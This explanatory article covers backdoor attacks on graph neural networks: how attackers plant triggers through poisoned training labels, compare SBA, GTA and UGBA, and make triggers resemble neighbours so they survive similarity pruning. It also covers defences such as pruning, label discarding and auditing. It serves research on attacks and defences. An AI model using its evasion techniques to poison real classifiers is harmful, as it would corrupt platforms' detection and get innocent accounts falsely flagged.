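# Attack budget, concealment and robustness in backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

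## What is a graph backdoor, and what are its budget, concealment and robustness?

A graph backdoor attack corrupts a graph neural network (GNN), a machine-learning model for networks of linked items, by tampering with its training data. The attacker plants a pattern, called the trigger, at a few places in the data so that the model learns to associate it with a class the attacker has chosen, called the target class. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when the attacker adds the trigger to a new item, the model assigns that item to the target class regardless of its true class. Researchers studied backdoors in image classifiers, where the trigger may be a small patch of pixels, before the first graph versions appeared in 2020 and 2021.

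The danger is clearest when an organisation uses a GNN to detect wrongdoing. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang and Dai, 2024) gives the example of fraud detection in a transaction network, where a criminal who has poisoned the training data could disguise illegal transfers by attaching triggers to them. The example is hypothetical, and the paper's experiments used public benchmark data.

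### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and links, also called edges, between pairs of them. In a social network, the nodes are accounts and the links are friendships or follows. Each node also has features, a list of numbers that describe it, such as an account's age or how often it posts.

A GNN classifies a node by message passing: it computes the node's representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Take three accounts and a single feature, the number of web links an account posts per day. Ann posts 2, Ben 1 and Cara 3. Ann is friends with both of the others, who don't know each other. In its simplest form, one step of message passing replaces each number by the average over the account and its friends:

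- Ann: (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2
- Ben: (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5
- Cara: (3 + 2) / 2 = 2.5

Suppose the model flags an account as malicious when this average exceeds 5. At first, it flags nobody. Then an attacker opens a fake account that posts 18 links a day and befriends Ann. Her average becomes (2 + 1 + 3 + 18) / 4 = 6, so the model flags her, although she has done nothing. A second step would spread the effect to Ben, giving him a value of 3.75 instead of 1.75. In a GNN with K layers, a node influences only nodes up to K links away.

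Real models do more than average. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2017, one layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(D^{-1/2}(A+I)D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

where $H^{(l)}$ holds the representations of all nodes at layer $l$, one row per node. The matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, and adding the identity matrix $I$ counts each node among its own neighbours. The diagonal matrix $D$ holds each node's number of neighbours, itself included, and scales the sum so that well-connected nodes don't swamp the rest. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, often one that sets negative numbers to zero.

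A backdoor corrupts the weights. The fake account in the example succeeded because its feature value was large enough to push the average past the threshold. An attacker who can influence training can make the weights sensitive to a particular combination of features, so the attached nodes no longer need such large values.

Message passing works well on many real graphs because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. If friends resemble one another, averaging over them removes noise. A defender can also check for friendships that don't fit this pattern, such as one between Ann and an account that posts 18 links a day.

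### The attack, step by step

*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the attack with a social network that trains a GNN to find malicious users. Many of the labels come from user reports, which an attacker can also file, and fake accounts can serve as triggers. An attacker who wants to be able to get any account flagged would choose "malicious" as the target class.

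1. The attacker chooses some real accounts to poison. Early attacks chose them at random.
2. The attacker attaches a trigger to each of these poisoned nodes, for instance by opening three fake accounts, linking them to one another and linking one of them to the real user. The same trigger may serve everywhere. Alternatively a trigger generator, a small neural network, takes in the features of a node and puts out the features and internal links of a trigger made for that node.
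3. The attacker reports the poisoned accounts, and the platform records them as malicious.
4. The platform trains its GNN as usual. The poisoned accounts have little in common except their triggers, so training can fit their labels most easily by giving weight to the trigger.
5. Later the attacker links a fresh set of fake accounts to a target node, perhaps the account of a business rival, and the model flags it.

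Backdoors appeal to attackers largely because step 5 takes very little computation once the first four steps are done. Dai and colleagues needed an average of 0.0017 seconds to attack each additional target node. Older attacks on GNNs searched for the best links to add or delete for each target, which took computation that grew with the square of the number of nodes. They also often required changes to accounts that the attacker did not control.

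An attacker can follow the same procedure on other graphs. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of a citation network used to rank papers, where an attacker could publish dummy papers that cite the target paper.

Step 3 is the most doubtful part of the running example. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, object that a dataset owner's experts often assign the labels, and that Twitter keeps its fake-account labels in a well-protected back-end system where an outsider could hardly alter them. The example therefore fits a platform that trusts its users' reports, but not most other settings. An attacker who cannot change labels has to use a clean-label attack, which attaches triggers only to nodes already in the target class.

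### What the attacker sees and controls

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the usual threat model for graph backdoors, the attacker has the training data but doesn't know the architecture of the victim's GNN. Dai and colleagues use this model, as do Zhang and Dai. Their attacker can add triggers and labels to a limited number of nodes before training and add triggers to target nodes afterwards, but cannot control the training itself. In both papers the poisoned nodes come from the unlabelled part of the graph, so the attacker adds new labels rather than overwriting existing ones.

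Some papers vary these terms. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) limits the attacker to a sample of the training data. In *Graph Backdoor*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020) instead assume an attacker who tampers with a pretrained GNN and releases it for others to build on. In *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) assume a defender who holds the poisoned graph but doesn't know which nodes carry triggers or which class is the target.

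Most of this research also works in the inductive setting, in which the test nodes are absent from the training graph. For example, a social network applies a trained model to people who joined after training. In the transductive setting, the test nodes are in the graph during training, but without labels. The inductive setting is harder for the attacker, who cannot fit a trigger to a known target in advance and needs a trigger, or a generator, that will work on unseen nodes.

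So far the task has been node classification, where the model labels every node in one large graph. In graph classification, the model labels each of many small graphs as a whole. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) treated the detection of fake Twitter users as graph classification. It represented each of 1,481 users by a separate graph of the user, the accounts they follow or are followed by, and the links among them, with about 63 nodes on average. The target class was "genuine", so the attack let fake users pass as genuine. The trigger rewired the links among a few randomly chosen nodes within a graph, without adding any nodes.

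That experiment also separates the effect of the backdoor from that of merely disturbing the graphs. A clean model already classified 19% of the fake users as genuine. The share was 24% with the trigger only in the test graphs, 28% with it only in the training graphs, and 82% with it in both. Most of the effect therefore comes from having the same trigger in the training and test graphs.

### The benchmark graphs

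Work on node classification often uses four public datasets. Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv are citation networks, in which nodes are papers. Flickr links image captions that share properties. The accuracy column gives Dai and colleagues' results for GNNs trained without any attack, averaged over three architectures.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Classes | Accuracy without attack | One class in all, as a share |
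|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 83.1% | 14.3% |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 84.9% | 33.3% |
| Flickr | 89,250 | 899,756 | 7 | 46.4% | 14.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 | 65.5% | 2.5% |

OGB-arxiv is the largest of the four graphs, though it is much smaller than a real social network with millions of users. To imitate the inductive setting, Dai and colleagues removed a random 20% of the nodes before the attack. They used half of these as target nodes and the other half as clean test nodes.

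### Budget, success and hiding

The attack budget is the number of poisoned nodes allowed in training. Trigger size, the number of nodes in one trigger, is limited separately. Dai and colleagues allowed 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 160 on OGB-arxiv, with at most three nodes per trigger. In the running example, that means up to 30 and 480 fake accounts, so the budget as usually quoted understates how many accounts the attacker has to create.

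*On the Robustness of Graph Reduction Against GNN Backdoor* (Zhu, Mandulak and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for limiting the attack budget. Fake accounts and the social engineering around them cost money and take effort, and extensive changes to a graph are easy to detect. The paper counts trigger size as part of the budget, which is one of several ways papers differ in how they measure it.

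Attack success rate (ASR) measures whether the backdoor works:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test nodes assigned to the target class}}{\text{all triggered test nodes}}$$

For graph classification, ASR is the same fraction, calculated over graphs instead of nodes. Even a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero, because it can put a node in the target class by mistake or because the node belongs there. Zhang and colleagues removed the second possibility in their Twitter study by testing only graphs whose true class was not the target. The last column of the table gives the ASR expected if a model picked classes at random, which is a rough baseline. Compared with that baseline, an ASR of 30% would be unimpressive on Pubmed but considerable on OGB-arxiv.

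Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on test data without triggers. Its baseline is the accuracy of a model trained on the untouched graph, since 46% is normal on Flickr but would be very low on Cora. An attacker wants the two accuracies to be close, because a platform that saw accuracy collapse on its own validation data would probably not deploy the model.

Concealment is how hard it is to tell poisoned nodes and triggers from clean data. Papers also call it stealth, evasiveness or unnoticeability, and they define it differently, so a claim that an attack is hidden means little unless it specifies who is checking and what they check for. Zhang and colleagues called an attack stealthy if it barely reduced clean accuracy. Xi and colleagues also considered changes in graph statistics, such as the average number of links per node. For Dai and colleagues, an unnoticeable attack poisons few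 nodes and links only nodes with similar features. Zhang and Dai ask whether an outlier detector would pick out the trigger.

The robustness of an attack is how much of its success remains after a defence. Researchers run the attack, apply the defence and measure ASR again. (A robust GNN, by contrast, is a model built to resist attack.) Concealed attacks are often robust too, because a defence that looks for triggers can't remove the ones it misses. But a defender who deletes links at random may break a concealed trigger without noticing it, and a conspicuous trigger will survive a defence that checks for some other property.

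### The attacker's optimisation problem

The attacker wants triggers that will fool a model which does not exist yet and whose weights will depend on the triggers themselves. Dai and colleagues write this as one optimisation problem inside another. With slightly simplified notation, the outer problem is

$$\min_{V_P,\,\theta_g}\ \sum_{v_i \in V_U} l\left(f_{\theta^*}(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\right)$$

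subject to

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{v_i \in V_L} l\left(f_{\theta}(G_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} l\left(f_{\theta}(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\right)$$

$$|V_P| \le \Delta_P, \qquad |g_i| \le \Delta_g, \qquad g_i \text{ passes a test of concealment}$$

The second line describes the victim's training. $f_\theta$ is a GNN with weights $\theta$. $V_L$ is the set of nodes with clean labels, $v_i$ is a node, $y_i$ is its label, and $G_i$ is the part of the graph around $v_i$ from which the GNN computes its prediction. The loss $l$ (cross-entropy) is large when the model gives a low probability to the stated class. $V_P$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $g_i$ is the trigger for node $v_i$, $a(G_i, g_i)$ is $G_i$ with that trigger attached, and $y_t$ is the target class. Training fits the weights $\theta^*$ to the clean and poisoned labels together.

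The first line is the attacker's aim. $\theta_g$ is the weights of the trigger generator, which produces every $g_i$. The attacker chooses $V_P$ and $\theta_g$ so that the trained model predicts $y_t$ for any node of the unlabelled set $V_U$ that is given a trigger. These nodes stand in for the real targets, which the attacker cannot access in the inductive setting. In the constraints, $|V_P|$ is the number of poisoned nodes, limited by the attack budget $\Delta_P$, and $|g_i|$ is the number of nodes in a trigger, limited by $\Delta_g$. For concealment, Dai and colleagues require a minimum similarity across every link that the trigger creates, while Zhang and Dai cap the score from an outlier detector.

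Nobody solves this problem exactly. The attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, so they train their own GNN as a surrogate. Every change to the generator also changes $\theta^*$, so an exact solution would require training the surrogate from scratch each time. Dai and colleagues pick the poisoned nodes first, then alternate between five short updates of the surrogate and one of the generator. Their surrogate is a two-layer GCN, and they test the resulting triggers on three architectures to see whether the attack transfers.

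Clean accuracy enters this problem only indirectly, through the sum over clean labels that the victim minimises anyway. Robustness has no term, because the problem assumes that the victim trains on the poisoned graph without applying a defence. Robustness can therefore enter only through the concealment test, which amounts to a guess about what a defender will check.

### Why the three aims might conflict

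With a small budget, the trigger appears only a few times among thousands of clean training examples, so each appearance must have a strong effect on the victim's model. The obvious way to achieve this is to use a trigger unlike anything else in the graph, but that is also the easiest kind to find. A trigger that resembles ordinary neighbours is harder for the model to learn, so the attacker may need more poisoned nodes or larger triggers, which are themselves risky. Each further check that a defence adds also rules out some triggers that would have worked. Still, improving one of budget, concealment or robustness does not necessarily worsen another. An attacker who has been wasting the budget on badly chosen nodes could poison fewer of them without giving anything up.

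## Why did early attacks need many poisoned nodes and still fail against pruning?

Researchers still use two attacks from 2020 as benchmarks for new work: Zhang and colleagues' subgraph-based backdoor attack (SBA), which they ran on the Twitter data described earlier, and Xi and colleagues' graph trojaning attack (GTA). *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026), which proposes a new defence, tests it against four attacks, including these two. Both attacks did well in their original settings. But when Dai and colleagues adapted them to poison one large graph, the attacker had to poison hundreds or thousands of nodes to get similar results, and a defender could undo most of the damage by deleting a tenth of the links.

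### SBA: one random subgraph

In SBA, the attacker chooses the trigger's size and density (the share of possible links it contains), then generates a random subgraph with the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each possible link appears independently with the same probability. By default, Zhang and colleagues used a density of 0.8, made the trigger a fifth as large as the dataset's average graph, and poisoned 5% of the training graphs. In the Twitter dataset, the attacker poisons about 49 of 987 training graphs, rewiring 13 accounts in each so that about 62 of the 78 possible pairs are linked.

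The attacker wants a pattern that clean graphs don't contain, so that the model can associate it with the target class without interference from ordinary examples. A fully connected subgraph would work, but a defender could search for one, so Zhang and colleagues used random subgraphs. They also tried two generators that imitate natural networks, but the attack succeeded less often with either. They suspect that the model had more trouble telling these triggers from the rest of the graph. When they thinned the Twitter graphs to various densities, the success rate dipped where the graphs were about as dense as the trigger. The earliest experiments therefore gave some evidence that a trigger that blends in is harder for a model to learn.

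SBA's triggers were nevertheless hard to find by their structure. Zhang and colleagues ran a detector for dense subgraphs and gave it the trigger size, but it located the trigger in only 5% of the Twitter graphs, and in 13% and 2% of the graphs in their two other datasets. On Twitter, deleting the subgraphs it detected lowered the attack success rate from 82% to 77% and clean accuracy from 69% to 58%.

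Another defence worked better, at least against small triggers. The model classifies 100 copies of each graph, each keeping a random 10% of the node pairs, and takes a majority vote. This cut the attack's success rate on Twitter by 39 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. But the attack became more robust when the attacker enlarged the trigger from 20% to 30% of an average graph, and the same defence then cut the success rate by less than one point.

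### GTA: a learned trigger for each input

GTA replaces the fixed pattern with a trigger generator. In Xi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker supplies the pretrained model and so can alternate between training it and training the generator. The attacker updates the model to keep its representations of clean graphs close to those of the original model, then updates the generator so that graphs with triggers get representations close to those of the target class. To build a trigger, the generator encodes each node of the subgraph that the trigger will replace, along with the node's surroundings. It then computes new features for every node and links the pairs whose encodings are similar enough.

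Xi and colleagues found that GTA, which tailors its trigger, succeeded more often than two attacks that use the same trigger everywhere. On a network of Bitcoin transactions, a fully connected trigger with one optimised feature vector succeeded 52.1% of the time. Optimising the links and each node's features separately raised this to 68.6%, and GTA reached 89.7%. On a network of Facebook pages, the figures were 42.6%, 59.6% and 69.1%.

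Xi and colleagues also tested whether a defender could detect the tampered model. They adapted Neural Cleanse, a defence from image classification. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would move all other inputs into that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The search exposed both attacks that used a universal trigger, but GTA's results looked much like a clean model's, probably because each graph had its own shortcut to the target class.

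Xi and colleagues found that GTA's success on the Bitcoin network rose by 15% when the attacker could change 50% of each replaced node's features instead of 1%, but clean accuracy also fell more.

### The budget test

Zhang and colleagues poisoned a percentage of whole graphs, and Xi and colleagues let the attacker train the model, so neither paper measured an attack budget in poisoned nodes. Dai and colleagues therefore had to build versions that poison one graph. The attacker in these versions picks nodes at random and attaches a trigger of up to three new nodes to each.

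In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a node's only feature was its number of links, so the trigger had no features of its own. Dai and colleagues had to give trigger nodes features, and did so in two ways. SBA-Samp copies features from randomly sampled nodes in the training graph, and SBA-Gen draws them from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of real nodes' features. Their version of GTA trains the generator only for attack success, without constraining what the triggers look like.

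They tested all three on OGB-arxiv. The victim model was GraphSAGE, a GNN architecture designed to handle nodes absent from training. The last three columns give the attack success rate (ASR).

| Poisoned nodes | Trigger nodes added, at most | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 240 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 720 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 1,200 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
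| 800 | 2,400 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 7,200 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

With 80 poisoned nodes, both forms of SBA failed completely. GTA reached 37.4%, well above the random-guess baseline of 2.5% but too low for an attacker to rely on. GTA's gains from adding nodes also shrank quickly. Going from 80 to 240 nodes added 25 points, while going from 800 to 2,400 added 12.

Dai and colleagues say these budgets are large because a big graph contains a lot of clean data, SBA's triggers are handmade, and all three attacks choose their poisoned nodes at random.

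The table most directly supports the point about handmade triggers. GTA needed 400 nodes to do about as well as SBA-Samp did with 2,400, and since both chose nodes at random in the same graph, the difference must come from the trigger. The choice of features also mattered, since SBA-Gen beat SBA-Samp at every budget. Sampled features may be a weaker signal than generated ones because they belong to real papers, which also appear in the clean data under other labels.

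The effect of abundant clean data is less clear. *FedLSG* (2026), which studies several parties training one model without pooling their data, strengthened SBA, but the attack still scored 0% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The paper attributes this to message passing, which it says dilutes the influence of a few poisoned nodes in a large graph. But a node influences only its neighbourhood, however large the rest of the graph is. Dilution during training seems a better explanation, because the weights have to fit every clean label as well as the few false ones. The number of neighbours may matter too. Cora has about two links per node, OGB-arxiv seven and Flickr ten, so one extra link counts for less in the larger graphs. Size alone can't be decisive, because in Dai and colleagues' experiments GTA reached 88.6% on Flickr with 80 poisoned nodes, while both forms of SBA scored zero.

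An attacker who selects nodes at random may use much of the budget on similar nodes, which teach the model the same thing repeatedly. The budget test doesn't isolate this effect, since no attack in it chose its nodes deliberately. GBAST provides some evidence. According to the survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024), it works much like SBA but places triggers at central points of the graph. Dai and colleagues measured 55.1% for GBAST on Pubmed with a GCN as the victim, against 26.4% for SBA-Samp and 28.8% for SBA-Gen. Better placement therefore helped a handmade trigger, but learning the trigger helped more, since GTA reached 92.8% with randomly chosen nodes.

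### Pruning by similarity

A search for dense subgraphs or for a universal shortcut leaves out something simpler, namely whether a trigger resembles the node next to it. Dai and colleagues built two defences on this check, which relies on homophily. The steps are:

1. The defender computes the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes on every link.
2. The defender sets a threshold. Dai and colleagues chose it so that about 10% of links fell below it, which gave roughly 0.1 on Cora, 0.2 on Pubmed, 0.4 on Flickr and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv.
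3. The defender deletes every link below the threshold. This is Prune.
4. In Prune+LD, where LD stands for label discarding, the defender also throws away the labels of the nodes at both ends of each deleted link.
5. The defender trains the GNN on what remains.

Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers have the same proportions:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert y \rVert}$$

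The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries. The denominator is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If no entry is negative, the result lies between 0 and 1.

Take Ann and her friends again, and suppose the platform now records three features for each account: web links, photos and comments per day. Ann's are (2, 4, 4), Ben's (1, 4, 8), Cara's (3, 2, 6) and the fake account's (18, 0, 0). Then:

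- Ann and Ben: (2 + 16 + 32) / (6 × 9) = 0.93
- Ann and Cara: (6 + 8 + 24) / (6 × 7) = 0.90
- Ann and the fake account: 36 / (6 × 18) = 0.33

With a threshold of 0.8, pruning keeps Ann's links to her friends and removes her link to the fake account. Her average for web links drops from 6 back to 2, and the model no longer flags her. If the trigger consists of three identical fake accounts, the links among them survive because their similarity is 1, but that doesn't help the attacker once the link to Ann is gone.

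If the attacker has reported Ann as malicious, Prune leaves that label in place, even though nothing in her features or friendships now explains it. Prune+LD removes the label along with the link, so the model never trains on it.

The defender can prune without knowing what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether anyone has attacked. But most of the links that pruning deletes are genuine. After Dai and colleagues set aside a fifth of the nodes for testing, about 64% of OGB-arxiv's links, or 750,000, should remain in the training graph. Pruning a tenth of them deletes 75,000. Even 2,400 triggers account for at most 9,600 links, counting three inside each trigger and one to the poisoned node, so at least 65,000 of the deleted links must be genuine.

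The results below are for 2,400 poisoned nodes. SBA's figures without a defense are lower than in the budget test, though the paper describes the same settings for both.

| Defence | ASR, SBA-Samp | ASR, SBA-Gen | ASR, GTA | Clean accuracy under GTA | Accuracy on an unpoisoned graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| Prune | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% | 64.5% | 62.2% |
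| Prune+LD | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

GTA had been the strongest attack, and its success rate fell the most under pruning. Its generator was trained only for attack success, and Dai and colleagues found that the links around its triggers connected much less similar nodes than clean links did. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, compared GTA's triggers on Cora and found that almost all of them had collapsed to a single feature vector. GTA is meant to make a separate trigger for each node, but here it had learned nearly the same one for all of them. This helps explain the low similarity, because a single vector can't resemble many different nodes at once.

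Prune lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on the graph poisoned by GTA and by 3.3 points on an unpoisoned graph. Dai and colleagues call the effect negligible, which is fair only for the poisoned graph, and they don't explain the difference. The larger figure matters more to a platform that doesn't know whether anyone has attacked it, because it would lose that much accuracy every time it pruned a clean graph. The loss was similar on Cora (83.1% to 79.7%) and Flickr (46.4% to 43.0%), but pruning didn't reduce accuracy on Pubmed.

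Two later papers report that pruning did little against GTA. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) reports that GTA can alter the features of compromised nodes to imitate others, which makes Prune ineffective. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) reports that Prune barely changed GTA's figures on Cora in a system that combines a graph model with a language model. That experiment used a fixed threshold of 0.2, which may have deleted few links because language-model features are often fairly similar even for unrelated texts. Dai and colleagues' results therefore hold for triggers with no similarity constraint and a threshold fitted to the dataset.

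### Number and visibility are separate weaknesses

GTA was also easy to prune in Dai and colleagues' main experiments, which used much smaller budgets, so the large number of poisoned nodes does not explain why pruning worked. The table below gives GTA's success rates. The first four rows are averages over three victim architectures, and the last repeats the GraphSAGE result for comparison.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
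|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 90.25% | 17.63% | 18.35% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 86.64% | 28.10% | 22.00% |
| Flickr | 80 | 88.64% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| OGB-arxiv | 2,400 | 94.8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

Poisoning ten nodes on Cora did not protect the attack from pruning. Its success rate fell to 17.63%, close to the random-guess baseline of 14.3%, and on Pubmed it fell to 28.10%, below the baseline of 33.3%. The defender judges each link by the two nodes it connects, so the number of similar triggers attached elsewhere could matter only by shifting the pruning threshold. If dissimilar trigger links took up more of the 10% quota, the threshold would fall slightly, in the attacker's favour.

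A large budget can help an attack survive pruning. With GraphSAGE as the victim, Prune reduced SBA-Gen's success rate to 0.1% when there were 160 poisoned nodes, but only to 31.2% when there were 2,400. The reason may be that about half of SBA-Gen's links to poisoned nodes lie above the pruning threshold. Pruning would then leave 80 working triggers out of 160, and in the budget test 80 poisoned nodes achieved almost nothing. It would leave 1,200 out of 2,400, enough for a success rate between 54% and 86%. If the defender also pruned half the triggers from the target nodes, the final rate would be between 27% and 43%. The one-half is a guess, but it fits both results fairly well. GTA gained much less from its extra nodes, presumably because far fewer of its links passed the threshold.

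### What a large budget exposes

An attacker who poisons 2,400 nodes does run a greater risk from a different kind of defender, one who audits accounts and labels. The 7,200 fake nodes would enlarge the training graph by about 5%, and in a citation network the attacker would have to publish each one as a dummy paper.

The false labels stand out more than the fake nodes because labels are scarce. In Dai and colleagues' main experiments, only 10% of nodes had labels, which on OGB-arxiv is between 13,500 and 17,000, depending on whether the 10% includes the test nodes. If the budget test used the same split, 2,400 false labels would make up 12% to 15% of all labels, and 80 would make up about 0.5%. If an auditor rechecked 50 labels at random and recognised every false one among them, the chance of catching at least one would be between 21% and 26% with 80 poisoned nodes and above 99% with 2,400.

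The auditor may not even have to recheck individual labels, since every false label assigns the same class, and the size of that class could reveal the attack. With 40 classes, an average class on OGB-arxiv would have between 340 and 420 genuine labels. Adding 80 false labels would make it about a fifth to a quarter larger, which could pass for natural variation, but adding 2,400 would make it roughly seven times as large. Clean accuracy would not reveal the attack, because with 2,400 poisoned nodes it stayed between 65.1% and 65.6% for all three attacks, practically the same as on the clean graph.

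These are calculations, and Dai and colleagues didn't run an audit. A real auditor would also find accidental labelling errors and would have to decide whether a single error was suspicious, which favours an attacker who poisons few nodes.

The number of poisoned nodes affects how visible each trigger is when a defender compares triggers with one another. Liu and colleagues look for dense clusters of nodes with nearly identical features, then check whether the nodes in a cluster also have the same number of links. GTA's triggers are near-copies of one another, so they form such a cluster. Each additional poisoned node adds at least one more copy, so a larger budget should make every trigger easier for this defence to find, including those that would have escaped notice on their own.

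## How can fewer poisoned nodes and similar-looking triggers achieve the same effect?

After testing SBA and GTA, Dai and colleagues developed their own attack, the unnoticeable graph backdoor attack (UGBA). It chooses poisoned nodes by clustering instead of at random, and its generator learns to make each trigger similar to the node it is attached to. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv for each attack, pruning lowered UGBA's attack success rate only from 96.59% to 93.07%, while it lowered GTA's from 75% to almost zero.

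### Choosing the nodes to poison

To avoid wasting the budget on similar nodes, Dai and colleagues look for a varied set of nodes that are each typical of many others, because a trigger that works on a typical node will probably also work on the nodes that resemble it. The procedure is:

1. The attacker trains a GCN on the clean labels. For each node, the GCN produces a representation, a list of numbers that reflects the node's features and its neighbourhood.
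2. The attacker groups the unlabelled nodes by the class the GCN predicts for them and drops the group for the target class. A node that already looks like the target class would teach the model little about the trigger, because its own features explain the label.
3. K-means clustering divides each remaining group into K clusters. It repeatedly assigns every node to the nearest cluster centre, then moves each centre to the average of its nodes.
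4. The attacker scores every node and takes the same number from each cluster, so that the poisoned set covers all the non-target classes.

The score of a node $v_i$ is

$$m(v_i) = \lVert h_i - h_c \rVert_2 + \lambda \cdot \deg(v_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the node's representation, $h_c$ is the centre of its cluster, $\deg(v_i)$ is its number of links, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The distance measures how untypical the node is. The second term is there because the node nearest the centre may have many links, and a false label on such a node would harm predictions for its neighbours, which could draw attention to the attack.

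Both terms measure something the attacker wants to avoid, so the best nodes should have the lowest scores. Yet Dai and colleagues write, in the main text and again in the appendix, that they take the highest. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.02 and a cluster contains three accounts:

| Account | Distance from centre | Friends | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0.3 | 60 | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 |
| Eve | 0.4 | 5 | 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 |
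| Finn | 2.0 | 150 | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 |

Eve, a typical account with few friends, has the lowest score. Finn has the highest and is the worst choice on both counts, because he is unusual and has the most friends.

The most likely explanation is that the paper misstates the sorting order and the code sorts the other way. The README for the code that Dai and colleagues released lists a folder with the selected nodes for each dataset but doesn't give the sorting order, so it can't confirm this. *Backdoor Graph Condensation* (2024), which attacks a method for compressing a large training graph into a small synthetic one, reuses the score and also takes the highest values, although it too describes nodes near the centre as more representative. Anyone who reimplements UGBA from its paper alone may end up with a different attack.

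Spreading the budget over the non-target classes leaves few poisoned nodes in each. On OGB-arxiv, 160 nodes over 39 non-target classes is about four per class. On Cora, ten nodes over six classes is fewer than two per class, so clustering can do little more than ensure that each class is included.

### Keeping the trigger similar to its neighbour

UGBA's trigger generator, a two-layer neural network, outputs a feature vector for each trigger node and a matrix of scores that determines which trigger nodes are linked. For a three-node trigger on OGB-arxiv, where each node has 128 features, the generator outputs 384 feature values and nine link scores. Each score must be rounded to either a link or no link, but rounding provides no useful gradient for training. Dai and colleagues therefore round the scores when they build the trigger but use the unrounded scores when they update the generator.

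The generator must fool the surrogate model and also satisfy a similarity requirement, which takes the form of a hinge loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V}\ \sum_{(v_j, v_k) \in E_i} \max\left(0,\ T - \text{sim}(v_j, v_k)\right)$$

Here $V$ is the set of nodes in the training graph, and $E_i$ contains the links inside the trigger for node $v_i$ and the link that attaches the trigger to $v_i$. Similarity, written sim, is cosine similarity, the same measure that pruning uses, and $T$ is the lowest similarity the attacker wants. A link adds to the loss only if its similarity is below $T$, and the amount it adds is the difference.

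Ann, from the earlier example, has features (2, 4, 4) for web links, photos and comments per day. Suppose $T$ is 0.8 and the generator proposes two fake accounts in a chain, with features (8, 4, 1) and (1, 8, 4), and links the first to Ann.

- Ann and the first account have a similarity of 36 / 54 = 0.67, so the link adds 0.13.
- The two fake accounts have a similarity of 44 / 81 = 0.54, so their link adds 0.26.

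The total is 0.39, and training adjusts the generator to reduce it. If the accounts become (7, 4, 4) and (4, 7, 4), the similarities rise to 0.85 and 0.89 and the loss is zero. While the loss stays at zero, it doesn't affect the trigger, and the generator can change the accounts further to fool the model. A loss that simply rewarded similarity would keep changing the fake accounts until each had exactly the same proportions as Ann.

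However, cosine similarity compares only proportions. A fake account with features (18, 36, 36) has a similarity of 1 to Ann, even though it is nine times as active. It incurs no hinge loss and survives pruning, and its 18 web links a day raise Ann's average to 6, as the crude fake account did in the first example. UGBA's loss does not prevent this, and Zhang and Dai later showed that outlier detection can remove UGBA's triggers.

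The choice of $T$ depends on the defender's pruning threshold. When Dai and colleagues varied $T$ and measured success against Prune+LD, the attack needed values above 0.2 on Pubmed and about 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, which are also the pruning thresholds for those datasets. An attacker doesn't have to know the threshold, because they can use the training data to see how similar linked nodes usually are. The defender could raise the threshold, but that would delete more genuine links. On OGB-arxiv, the links around UGBA's triggers had similarities like those of clean links, while the similarities for GTA were much lower.

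### Training the generator and the surrogate in turn

UGBA trains the surrogate and the generator in alternation. After every five updates of the surrogate, the generator takes one step to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_g + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

where $\mathcal{L}_g$ is large when the surrogate fails to assign triggered nodes to the target class, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the similarity loss. The surrogate sees triggers only on the poisoned nodes, but the generator practises on every node in the training graph. That should help it at test time, when it has to produce triggers for nodes it has never seen.

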